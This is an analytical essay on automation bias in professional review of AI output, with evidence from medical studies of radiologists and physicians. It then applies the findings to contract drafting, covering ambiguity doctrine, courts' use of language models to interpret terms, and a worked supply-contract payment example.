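In the best-known earlier experiment, published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

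In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with text. They gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk and a sentence interpreting it. Each case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from it. Each resident saw one version of each case and recommended a biopsy, more imaging, a follow-up or routine annual screening.

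The table gives the share of correct classifications in the 2023 experiment, as Sánchez reports them, and the share of correct recommendations in the 2026 one:

| Readers | AI advice right | AI advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 2023, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 2023, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| 2026, early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
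| 2026, advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Experience protected readers partially in the 2023 study and almost completely in the 2026 study. The studies' designs may explain the difference. Half of the estimates in the 2026 study were wrong, some of them wildly, so attentive residents soon had reason to distrust them, whereas the 2023 readers began with ten correct suggestions. The residents also read the findings in words, so it was obvious when a low risk estimate contradicted a worrying description. With only ten residents in each group, the difference could also be partly due to chance.

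Every case in the 2026 study included an AI estimate, so the gap between the two columns combines the benefit of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice. Only the harm is automation bias, though both effects matter to an employer.

The early-stage residents had doubts. Their median confidence in the wrong estimates was 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the right ones, yet they still misjudged more than half of the cases with wrong estimates. A junior lawyer may similarly feel uneasy about a payment clause and approve it anyway.

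People can also defer too readily to other people. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, doctors received the same wrong advice attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. Labeling the clause as drafted by software may therefore do little to make a partner read it more carefully than an associate's work.

### Missing what the assistant did not mark

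Sánchez also describes a small eye-tracking study of omission errors. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 breast-screening cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the software had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share they found) was 39% with the prompts and 71% without them. The test set contained far more AI errors than a screening clinic would see.

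Some participants in the U-Lens experiment neglected unmarked text in the same way. The cost model left out this effect because it treated each ambiguity separately.

Suppose a lawyer reading alone would find 71% of the ambiguities in a contract with 10 ambiguous clauses. The detector described earlier flags 7 of them. With its help, she acts on 80% of the correct flags but finds only 39% of the ambiguities it missed. Her review would be slightly worse, since she would find 6.8 of the 10 instead of 7.1. A lawyer who finds only 30% alone would go from 3 to about 6, even if the share she found in unflagged clauses fell by the same proportion.

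The percentages for unaided reading and for missed cases come from mammography, so they only illustrate the effect. But they give firms a good reason to test a detector by counting all the ambiguities their lawyers find in a contract, because counting only the flagged ones would miss the loss of attention to the unflagged parts.

### Checking AI drafts at work

Answering patients' messages resembles legal drafting more than diagnosis does, because the doctor edits an AI draft and sends it under her own name. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one physician corrected all four. Medical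 Economics reports that some of the errors had serious safety implications. Even so, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four faulty drafts. The average was only slightly above 13, so the miss rates must have been similar, and a single unusually subtle error can't explain the result. The physicians caught about a third of the errors, close to the 30% assumed in the cost model for an unflagged wrong reading. The experiment didn't include drafts written by people, so it can't show whether the physicians would have checked a colleague's reply more carefully.

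Outside simulations, clinicians often don't use the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyzed the records of 75 professionals at a New York health system and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found low uptake in other pilots too, and clinicians nearly always had to edit a draft before sending it. Clinicians clearly don't accept every draft, but low uptake doesn't show how carefully they check the ones they use.

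Omissions may be the hardest thing to check in a draft. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 patient conversations in which AI drafts often left out follow-up questions. A doctor editing such a draft has to notice the missing question, much as a lawyer has to notice that nobody asked about the instalments.

In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed 126 professionals at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used general-purpose AI tools at least weekly for documents such as referral letters and discharge summaries. These regular users said they checked an average of 70% of the AI's outputs line by line before putting them in the record, and 64% had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's care.

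Users who trusted the tools more tended to check less, although the correlation was modest (−0.31). Those who had seen a serious error reported checking 74% of outputs, compared with 64% for the others. Stoiacovici and colleagues suggest that seeing errors makes people more careful, but people who check more will also find more errors. All the figures are self-reported, so actual checking may be less thorough.

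These users didn't especially trust the tools' accuracy, giving it an average trust score of 44 out of 100. They also estimated that the tools saved them 26 minutes a day. Checking every line would use up some of that time, so a hospital that budgets for the full saving in effect discourages its staff from checking.

When people do check, they can remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from consultations, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a clause based on the wrong reading of an ambiguity may be harder to spot than a misheard word, because the clause still makes sense, while a misheard word often makes nonsense of its sentence.

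### Reviewers who resisted bad advice

The evidence for automation bias is weaker in some of the settings most like professional work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine gave experts tasks unlike their jobs, or gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did familiar tasks, the effect was much weaker or absent. The survey suggests that much of the apparent bias comes from participants who have no incentive to review the advice properly.

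That can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists in the 2023 experiment were experts doing a familiar task. But they might have taken more care if a patient had depended on their answers.

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians with AI suggestions included the right diagnosis in their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for those without. Clinicians rarely abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. However, the errors in this trial were GPT-5's own, and many may have been on cases that the clinicians also found hard, where they would have had few correct answers to abandon. Planting errors, as the Pakistani trial did, is a better test of whether clinicians will follow wrong advice, but it makes such advice unrealistically common.

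Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide the largest body of contrary evidence in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. They randomly assigned 2,069 patients in western China to use a chatbot alone before seeing a specialist, to use it with help from staff, or to go straight to the specialist. The chatbot asked about the patient's history and wrote the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests.

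Tao and colleagues then tested whether the specialists' notes could be used to identify which patients had used the chatbot, but the classification was little better than chance. The notes also did not differ significantly in history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. Around two-thirds of the chatbot's diagnoses agreed with the specialist's, but the specialists apparently reached similar conclusions without its help.

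This is good evidence that the reports didn't change the specialists' decisions in general, but weaker evidence that specialists would catch a wrong report. The researchers planted no errors, and copying a mostly correct report would be hard to detect in a comparison of whole groups. The specialists also spent an average of only 15 seconds on each report, then questioned the patient and wrote their own notes.

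Working from the sources first may be much of what protected the specialists, although the trial didn't test that. A lawyer reviewing an AI draft is in a different position, because the assistant's text becomes the contract unless she changes it.

### Lawyers and officials

There is much less evidence on lawyers, and most of it concerns invented citations. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) describes an Australian murder case in which a King's Counsel, a senior barrister, relied on judgments that an AI had made up and later apologized to the court. The case shows that even senior lawyers don't always check AI output. But cases like this don't reveal how often lawyers miss such errors, because the errors they catch never reach a court.

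*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India. Those who had encountered fabricated citations said they checked AI output more often, as in the Romanian hospital, and it is just as unclear whether the encounters led to more checking or more checking led to the encounters. The study proposes extending the research to practising advocates and judicial officers to test whether professional experience reduces the bias.

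Even a good estimate of how often reviewers catch fake citations would probably be too optimistic for ambiguities. A lawyer can search for a judgment and discover that it doesn't exist, but no database records which delivery the parties had in mind.

The nearest comparison for officials is with military cadets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave an identification task with AI advice to members of the public and to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. When the task was easy and the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the public. Both rates are far lower than the radiologists' error rates, perhaps because bad advice is easier to reject on an easy task. Interpreting "new vehicles" in a statute is harder, and an official may have no clear answer of her own to compare with the draft.

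### Readings that are wrong but reasonable

In nearly all of these experiments, the reviewer had enough evidence to see that the advice was wrong. When an assistant has silently resolved an ambiguity, the reviewer may have no such evidence. For example, a clause that makes the whole price due 30 days after the final instalment is consistent with the term sheet and the delivery schedule, and is wrong only if the parties meant something else.

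How hard the error is to catch depends on what the reviewer knows. The clinician who dictated "restart her metoprolol 50" knows which form she meant, so she may notice "twice a day" more easily than a subtle diagnostic error. She may also see the drug and the number she dictated and sign without reading the rest. A partner reviewing a contract that an associate negotiated may not know what the client intended. She will probably catch this kind of error no more often than reviewers catch plain ones, since reading the draft more carefully won't reveal it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI output more as it becomes harder to verify.

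One study of patient messages comes closer to testing this kind of choice. MHA Online's *Patients Not Told AI Drafted Messages From Their Doctors* reports that physicians who used AI drafts agreed more with one another, and that their replies resembled the drafts in content. The researchers suggested that physicians might be adopting the model's assessment as well as its phrasing. Their replies were not necessarily wrong, but where several would have been acceptable, the draft may have determined which one the patient received, just as a silent resolution can determine when a buyer pays.

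The finding also casts doubt on a common safeguard, having a second person review the draft. If two lawyers review the same AI draft and agree that the payment clause is right, the draft may have led both of them to the same reading. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if one of them had worked out the payment dates from the term sheet before seeing the clause.

In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, a precise description of the assistant's choice helped people reject wrong moves. It should also help a reviewer who knows the intended result. She is more likely to catch a wrong reading if the draft comes with four due dates than if it has only a clause.

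### When warnings become noise

Prescribing software is the classic source of alert fatigue. An order-entry system compares each new order with the patient's record and interrupts the prescriber if it finds a problem, such as an allergy or a duplicate drug. Prescribers can usually override these alerts, and hospitals often measure fatigue by the override rate, the share of alerts that prescribers dismiss. But prescribers may also have good reasons to dismiss an alert, so the override rate alone doesn't show whether they are fatigued.

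The Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warned of a dangerous response to infection, illustrates the problem. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, as Sánchez reports, it detected only 33% of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Together with its specificity of 83%, those figures imply roughly the following for every 1,000 stays:

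| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 |

A clinician who dismissed 88% of these alerts might have judged every one correctly or dismissed them without looking. To find out, a hospital would have to review a sample of the dismissed alerts and count those that mattered. A law firm would have to do the same with its drafting flags, and the record of a dismissed flag may also matter if a client sues.

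The 12% share of correct alerts is almost the same as the 13% in the earlier example of 100 clauses. Sánchez notes that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and can't tell from them how well a model performs across a population. A lawyer who reviews one contract at a time has the same problem, so the firm or the vendor needs to pool results across contracts.

Reviewers may ignore alerts, but they may also follow wrong ones. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes misuse of automation, which means relying on it too much, from disuse, which false alarms often cause. Both can occur with the same kind of tool. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electronic prescribing in which erroneous alerts increased prescribing errors overall, so some prescribers must have followed alerts they should have dismissed. A mistaken flag in a contract could similarly lead a lawyer to reword a clause that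 was already right.

Designers have three obvious ways to reduce the burden: remove the alerts that seldom matter, sort the rest into tiers, and interrupt people only for the most serious. All three require the software to tell important alerts from trivial ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lawyer facing all 52 flags from the earlier example acts on 40% of the 7 correct ones. If the tool instead displays 12 flags prominently and puts the other 40 in a list, she acts on 80% of the correct flags in the first group and 20% of those in the second:

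| Arrangement | Correct flags among the prominent 12 | Correct flags she acts on |
|---|---|---|
| All 52 together | – | 2.8 |
| Two tiers, sorted well | 5 | 4.4 |
| Two tiers, sorted at random | 1.6 | 2.4 |

Good sorting raises the number of correct flags the lawyer acts on by more than half. Random sorting is worse than no sorting, because she reasonably treats the long list as unimportant and most of the correct flags are in it. A developer should therefore test how well the tool ranks flags before using the ranking to hide any. In drafting, it is probably better to rank flags by their likely consequences than by the assistant's confidence, since the model's uncertainty did not predict its mistakes in the puzzle experiment.

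Assistants should be even more selective about interruptions. A clinician can ignore a note in the margin, but she has to respond to a prompt that blocks the order. She has good reason to read such prompts if they are rare and always concern something like a doubled dose, but she may learn to click the first option if she also has to confirm the spelling of a ward name.

The New York study suggests that people will return to a tool they had mostly ignored if its output becomes more useful. The system drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that received no response, which gave clinicians more to review. Use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20% after the system's operators refined the instructions to the model, although other things may have changed over the same months.

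### Getting reviewers to think first

Having fewer flags gives reviewers more time for each one, but it doesn't make them question unflagged clauses. A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept advice, such as recording their own decision before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which such steps reduced over-reliance. Clinicians in the nephrology trial also answered before seeing the suggestion, and they seldom gave up correct answers, but the trial didn't isolate the effect of answering first.

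People who answer before seeing a model's response can still be misled by it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians tried each case, saw a model's response and tried again. When the response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse. Showing them the model's reasoning before a third attempt did not reduce the effect. However, the estimates were extremely imprecise, and the biased responses may not have harmed the answers that stayed the same.

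For the supply contract, a forcing step could require the lawyer to enter the due date and amount for each of the four deliveries before she sees the payment clause. The software would then calculate the dates and amounts under the clause and show her any differences. This tests the draft against what she intended, so it can expose a reading that is reasonable but wrong. In the shopping experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants also answered questions, but they had to compare the result with their answers themselves, and many didn't.

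The step works only if the lawyer knows the answer. If she guesses and her guess matches an error in the draft, the comparison will confirm the error. The form therefore needs a "don't know" option that sends the question to the client.

Explanations are less dependable. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A paragraph about why commercial parties usually prefer a single payment could make a wrong clause more persuasive. If the assistant instead quotes the line of the term sheet that the clause is based on, the lawyer can check it in seconds.

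General warnings about AI errors may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified images of tissue samples. Most groups had AI advice for the first 60 images, and none had it for the last 25. Warning people about the risk of error reduced how much they absorbed the AI's bias. But the participants did one short task, and a lawyer who sees the same warning above every draft for a year may stop noticing it.

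The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for labelling data and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. In a contract, changing the payment timing may mean rewriting clause 5 and adjusting the interest provisions in clause 9, while approving the draft takes one click. An assistant that flags the timing as ambiguous could prepare the changes to both clauses in advance, so that choosing the other reading also takes one click.

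## Ambiguity in contracts

An ambiguity that the reviewer misses may never cause trouble. In the supply contract, if the buyer pays for each delivery as it comes and the seller is satisfied, nobody will look at the payment clause again. The wording starts to matter if the companies fall out, or if one runs short of cash and finds a reading that helps it. A judge may then have to decide, mostly from the signed document, what "30 days after delivery" means.

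### How courts handle an ambiguous term

In the United States, England, Australia and other common-law countries, a court starts with the words of the contract. If the words have only one reasonable meaning, the court normally applies it without considering outside evidence. If they have more than one, the court can consider evidence such as trade customs, the parties' earlier dealings and, in some places, their negotiations.

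As Wang explains in *Prompts and Large Language Models* (2024), the parol evidence rule generally prevents a party from using earlier negotiations as evidence to add to, subtract from or vary the plain terms of a written contract. If a term is ambiguous, Australian courts will look at circumstances both parties knew about when they made the agreement.

A lot therefore depends on whether the court finds the words ambiguous. After Hurricane Katrina, insurers refused to pay for water damage in New Orleans because their policies excluded "flood". Policyholders argued that the word might not include water from levees that failed through negligence. If a court agreed that the word was ambiguous, they could present evidence about what the policies meant. The trial court did find it ambiguous. Arbel and Hoffman (2023), in *Generative Interpretation*, describe how a federal appeals court then consulted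 four dictionaries, an encyclopedia and two legal treatises before deciding that "flood" unambiguously meant any inundation, whatever its cause. A few months later, a Louisiana appeals court found the word ambiguous in a similar case, but the state's supreme court reversed that decision.

Some courts admit outside evidence more readily. In the *Trident* case, a group of lawyers and investors had borrowed $56 million at 12.25% under a note that said they "shall not have the right to prepay" the loan in its first 12 years. When interest rates fell, they tried to repay it anyway, citing another clause that set a fee for early repayment after a default. Judge Alex Kozinski thought the ban was perfectly clear, but he sent the case back to the lower court because he read California law as requiring judges to consider outside evidence however clear the text. The lender eventually won without a trial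 because its drafting was clear, but it still had to go to court.

If the evidence doesn't settle the meaning, the court may read the term against the party that drafted it. Wang describes this rule, *contra proferentem*, as a tie-breaker. It would hurt the buyer here, because the buyer's lawyer wrote the payment clause. However, commercial contracts often exclude the rule.

When a contract doesn't address a point, the court fills the gap with a standard rule or with the term it thinks the parties would have chosen. American sales law, for example, lets a seller who is entitled to deliver in lots demand payment for each lot if the price can be sensibly divided among the lots, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. That default would help a seller who wanted a quarter of the price after each instalment.

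Rectification, which American lawyers call reformation, lets a court correct a document whose words are clear but don't match what the parties agreed. The party that wants the correction has to prove the mismatch, and courts usually demand strong proof.

A silent resolution can be harder to correct than the ambiguity it replaced. Suppose the buyer and seller agreed by phone that the buyer would pay a quarter of the price after each delivery, but the assistant drafted a single payment after the final delivery. If the contract still said "30 days after delivery", the seller could use the call as evidence of what that meant. Under the assistant's clear clause, the seller would have to prove that the contract is mistaken.

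### Two honest readings

*Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864) shows what can happen when neither reading is better than the other. The buyer had agreed to take cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called the *Peerless*, but two ships of that name left Bombay, one in October and one in December. The seller offered the cotton from the December ship, and the buyer refused it, saying he had meant the October one. The court found for the buyer without giving reasons. Lawyers usually explain the result by saying there was no contract, because each side meant a different ship and nothing in the document favored either.

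Courts seldom go that far, and more often one side loses. In *Famiglio v. Famiglio*, a divorce case that Arbel and Hoffman describe, the husband had agreed to pay his wife an amount that rose with the number of years they had been married when either filed "a Petition" for divorce. She filed after seven years, dropped the case, and filed again after ten. She was owed $2.7 million if the first petition counted and $4.2 million if the second did. Both sides told the court that the phrase was unambiguous, and neither thought witnesses were necessary. A Florida appeals court decided that "a Petition" meant the first one.

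People often miss the other reading of a term because they assume everyone shares theirs. Arbel and Hoffman cite a 2008 experiment in which laypeople and judges interpreted contract terms and estimated how many others would agree with them. Both groups overestimated the agreement, and the judges overestimated it even among other judges. A lawyer who takes "30 days after delivery" to mean the final delivery may therefore see no reason to ask the client. An assistant can help by showing the lawyer the other reading, even if it can't tell which is right.

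### Vague terms that the parties want

Parties include other uncertain terms on purpose. A supplier might promise "reasonable efforts" to deliver by the first of each month. If dockworkers go on strike, the supplier has to look for another route, but it probably doesn't have to charter a plane. The contract doesn't specify how much effort is reasonable.

The economic argument for vague terms is that settling details now can cost more than the expected cost of a dispute later. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 different events could delay a delivery, and that negotiating the right response to each would cost £1,000. A full list would cost £20,000, whether or not any of the events happened. If "reasonable efforts" leaves a 5% chance of a dispute that costs £200,000, its expected cost is £10,000. The vague term is cheaper as long as the chance of a dispute stays below 10%.

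A vague standard also lets a court assess the supplier's conduct in light of what happened, while a detailed rule may fit badly if the strike takes an unexpected form. But the court can get it wrong, and a vague term favors whichever company can better afford to sue. Parties who trade with each other often and would rather avoid court may accept those risks.

An assistant that makes the term precise changes the deal. Changing it to "The Supplier shall deliver by the first of each month" makes the supplier liable if a strike delays delivery. The supplier might have asked for a higher price if it had known it was taking on this risk. Changing it to "The Supplier shall spend up to £5,000 on alternative transport" limits an obligation that had no fixed cap.

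The same argument does little to justify leaving the payment timing open. The question will almost certainly arise within a year, because the buyer has to pay on some date, and settling it now may take only one phone call. But if raising the point would reopen negotiation over the price, the client should decide whether to raise it.

### Clauses from small models

Models can also introduce vague wording that nobody asked for. In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) tested four small, cheap models on 22 types of clause, such as confidentiality and limits on liability. The prompts targeted 34 kinds of failure in contracts with businesses, consumers and governments. AI judges graded each clause from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (highly dangerous or likely to cause litigation) on nine qualities, including clarity, completeness and legal soundness.

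Overall, 36.3% of the clauses received a final grade of 3, which the study labels "ambiguous or risk-prone", and 22.9% received a 4, for problematic or potentially unenforceable clauses. Only seven clauses received a 5. (The study gives the total as 8,956 clauses in one place and 8,869 in another, and the percentages match the smaller number.)

| Model | Ready to use (grade 1) | Grade 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
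| GPT-5.4 Nano | 42.6% | 12.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 13.3% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 9.3% | 27.9% |

The 36.3% measures more than ambiguity, because a clause's final grade is its worst grade on any of the nine qualities. A perfectly clear clause gets a 3 if it leaves out a necessary exception. Narayanan and Singh chose this rule because an average could hide a serious defect, but the rule also makes poor final grades likely. If each quality independently had a 10% chance of scoring 3 or worse, 61% of clauses would get a final grade of 3 or worse, close to the 59% the study found. The prompts targeted particular failures, so ordinary requests might produce better clauses.

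The grading has weaknesses too. Three AI models scored each clause and then ranked one another's assessments, and the top-ranked assessment became the grade. One judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was also one of the four models tested. It had the lowest share of ready-to-use clauses, so there is no obvious sign that it favored itself. People reviewed only about 10% of the clauses, and Narayanan and Singh leave studies of agreement between graders to future work.

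The examples are more useful to a drafter than the percentages. Qwen wrote, "Disputes shall be resolved appropriately between the parties." This reads like a finished clause, but it names no court, governing law or procedure, so the parties would have to negotiate all three after a dispute had begun.

The study also lists "reasonable efforts" as problematic language in confidentiality clauses. That criticism is fair if the model added the phrase because it had nothing more specific to offer. But the prompts involved no real parties, so the judges couldn't know whether anyone wanted a flexible standard. A drafting assistant can usually find out. It should keep "reasonable efforts" if the phrase comes from the term sheet, and tell the lawyer if it added the phrase itself.

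### Asking a model what a contract means

Some judges and scholars have gone further and asked AI models to interpret contracts. *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* involved a dispute over whether "landscaping" in a contractor's insurance policy included installing an in-ground trampoline. In a concurring opinion, Judge Kevin Newsom asked AI models for the word's ordinary meaning. He argued that they can help predict how ordinary people use words because they learn from an enormous range of writing. In a later case, he described their role more cautiously, as an aid alongside dictionaries.

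Arbel and Hoffman make the fullest case for this approach. They argue that dictionaries and legal maxims are expensive and leave judges free to reach the result they prefer, while a model is cheap and anyone can repeat the query. One of their examples is a close match for the instalment problem. In *Stewart v. Newbury*, a New York case from 1917, a builder claimed monthly payments for work on a foundry, and the owner said nothing was due until the work was substantially complete. Their letters didn't mention timing, but they may have agreed by phone on payment "in the usual manner". Arbel and Hoffman asked two models how likely it was that the owner had to pay monthly, adding one piece of evidence at a time:

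| Evidence | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Letters only | 10% | 10% |
| Letters and phone call | 75% | 20% |
| Letters, phone call and industry custom | 95% | 90% |

This shows that a model can separate the effects of different pieces of evidence, and that two models can differ in how much the same evidence affects them. The phone call had a large effect on one model's answer and little effect on the other's. The final figures depend on accepting the builder's claim that monthly payment was the custom.

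In other cases the models disagreed with the courts. Arbel and Hoffman gave a GPT model the *Famiglio* agreement, and it assigned a 95% probability to the word "second" when it named the petition that counted. This is the probability of the next word in its answer, not the probability that the answer is right. There is no independent record of what the couple meant, so nobody can say whether the court or the model was mistaken.

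In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether models give stable answers to such questions. They used 138 short scenarios about insurance claims. In one, an artist fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from "an internal source". The researchers used nine question formats to ask 15 models whether the policy covered each claim. Some formats only changed "yes or no" to "no or yes" or swapped the order of two options. Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that the policy did, or did not, cover the claim.

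Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same conclusion in all nine question formats. The share of claims that one large Llama model found covered shifted by 46 percentage points when the statement it was asked to agree or disagree with changed from "covered" to "not covered". Three models gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios in the basic yes-or-no format. Purushothama and colleagues warn that a party could keep rewording the question until a model gave the answer that party wanted.

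The headline figure understates how well the better models did. GPT-4 reached the same conclusion in at least seven of the nine formats for 125 of the 138 scenarios, and one of the formats was a double negative that people also find hard. Most of the other models were small, and the researchers chose models with little training beyond text prediction because they were testing Newsom's argument about the amount of data. They also cite a follow-up study in which GPT-5 was fairly robust to changes in wording when it reasoned before answering.

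Stable answers can still be wrong. Purushothama and colleagues compared the models' answers with those of more than 1,300 people, about 30 for each scenario. With the most favorable format and a cut-off fitted to the human answers, GPT-4's probabilities predicted the majority view in 83% of scenarios. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61%. For the paint in the bathtub, GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, but only 17% of people favored it. GPT-5's answers in the follow-up study also correlated poorly with people's.

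Arbel and Hoffman warned about leading prompts, and for one case they asked each model 20 versions of the question at 10 randomness settings. Pooling the answers averages out the effects of particular wordings, but it can't correct an error that every version produces.

The two sides also judge the models by different standards. Purushothama and colleagues argue that a tool that is wrong about one time in six is too unreliable for a court. But the 2008 experiment suggests that judges can misjudge ordinary meaning too. Purushothama and colleagues also cite a study by Martínez in which GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of questions from real cases. Martínez concluded that models can track popular understanding at least as well as courts do. If that is right, a model could be a useful check on a judge's intuition even if it errs too often to replace the judge.

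*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) tests stronger models and measures success better, because its questions have a right answer. People and models read about three disputes and tried to predict a contract term that the researchers had hidden. Lawyers were right nearly 60% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100%, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 and GPT-5.4 scored between 88% and 97%, and the weakest model, GLM 5.1, scored 70%. Three disputes are too few to establish how well the models would do on contracts in general, but the results suggest that the best models can often guess what the parties agreed, if they reached an agreement. The buyer and seller may never have discussed the instalments, in which case there is no agreement about them to predict.

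### Recognizing doubt

In the insurance experiment, people could answer "can't decide", but the models had to choose between two answers. *LegalBench* (2023), a large collection of legal tests for AI, includes an early attempt to measure whether models recognize ambiguity. A model reads an insurance policy and a claim and answers "covered", "not covered" or "it's ambiguous". Online workers' votes determine the correct label. A claim counts as ambiguous under a policy unless the researchers can be statistically confident that at least half of all such workers would choose one answer. With 30 votes and a conventional 95% margin of error, about 21 workers would have to agree.

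*Thomson* (2026), a report on training AI models, describes this test as one of the few whose answers reflect a range of lay opinion rather than one expert's decision. Drafters need a warning that readers may disagree, and this test comes closer to providing one. But a vote among laypeople doesn't settle whether a court would find the policy ambiguous. A split vote might reflect careless reading, and a large majority might miss a technical meaning that insurers know.

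*A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) had three models compare 58 scenarios with each of 10 contracts and decide whether the contract covered the event, denied cover or didn't address it. Their most common mistake was to treat a contract that didn't address an event as one that denied cover. An insurer might refuse to pay in either case, but the difference matters to a drafter because a court can fill a gap much more freely than it can override an express refusal. An assistant that summarizes a supply contract as "no early payment allowed" when the contract doesn't mention early payment has invented a term.

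Unstable answers from an AI assistant are a serious defect for a judge, who has to choose one meaning. A lawyer drafting a contract can tolerate more of them. If the assistant's reading of a payment clause changes depending on whether the lawyer asks "Is the whole price due after the last delivery?" or "Is a quarter due after each one?", the lawyer can rewrite the clause before anyone signs it. At worst, the lawyer clarifies a clause that was already clear enough.

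### Prompts and notes as evidence

Work with an assistant leaves records that older drafting methods often didn't. The prompt, the flag and the note about an assumption may all still exist when the parties disagree. Wang considers whether a court could use the prompts, mainly under Australian law, and concludes that it depends on who saw them:

| Who saw the prompts | Could they help interpret an ambiguous term? | Could they help correct a shared mistake? |
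|---|---|---|
| One side only | No, because they show only that side's private intention | Yes |
| Both sides, who agreed on them | Possibly, as background that both sides knew | Yes |
| Both sides, who attached them to the contract | Yes, as part of the contract | Yes |
| Both sides, with no lawyers involved | Possibly, as background that both sides knew | Yes |

Wang expects the signed document to prevail if it contradicts the agreed prompts. Parties who attach the prompts to the contract also need a clause specifying which prevails, or they may create a new conflict. Wang also says a party might use its saved prompt to resist *contra proferentem*, by showing that the clause didn't match what it had asked for. This defense seems weak against a seller who never saw the prompt and relied on the clause.

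Assumption notes and flags probably work in a similar way. If the note about clause 5 stays in the files of the buyer's lawyer, it shows only what one side assumed, so it wouldn't help much with interpretation. It might support rectification, but only with evidence that the seller intended the same thing. If the lawyer sends the note to the seller with the draft and the seller signs without objecting, the seller will find it much harder to claim a different understanding.

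A private flag could also help the other side. In American law, if one party knows or has reason to know what the other means by a term, and the other is unaware of any difference, courts generally adopt the unaware party's meaning. Suppose the assistant warns the buyer's lawyer that the seller seems to expect a quarter of the price after each delivery, and the lawyer sends the ambiguous clause anyway. The record of that warning would be good evidence for the seller's reading, if the rules protecting lawyers' confidential work allowed the seller to obtain it. A flag that only listed two possible readings would be weaker evidence, because it wouldn't show what the seller thought.

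Wang recommends that lawyers keep their prompts and their reasons for choosing them. They should also keep the resulting drafts, since the same prompt can produce a different clause the next time. Wang acknowledges that admitting prompts as evidence could lead to a second dispute about whether someone had manipulated them. A sentence in the contract that both parties have agreed on avoids most of these problems.

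### The payment clause

Suppose the goods in the supply contract cost £400,000 and arrive in equal instalments after three, six, nine and twelve months. If the buyer pays quarterly, the first three £100,000 payments fall due nine, six and three months earlier than they would under a single final payment. At 8% interest a year, the difference is worth £12,000. The buyer might also become insolvent just after the last delivery, when it would owe £400,000 if a single payment was due and £100,000 if it had been paying quarterly.

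Assuming, as before, that the assistant is right 90% of the time and the lawyer catches 30% of unflagged errors, resolving the ambiguity silently has an expected cost of about £840 in lost interest alone. A flag that raises the catch rate to 80% cuts this to about £240, plus the time to read it. A £200 phone call to the client costs slightly less than the flag and leaves the commercial decision to the client.

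The assistant's choice also affects what the parties can argue about later:

| What the assistant does | What the parties sign | If they disagree later |
|---|---|---|
| Resolves it silently | A clear clause that may be wrong | The losing side has to prove a mistake in the document |
| States its assumption to the lawyer only | The same clause, if the lawyer accepts it | The private note is of little help with interpretation |
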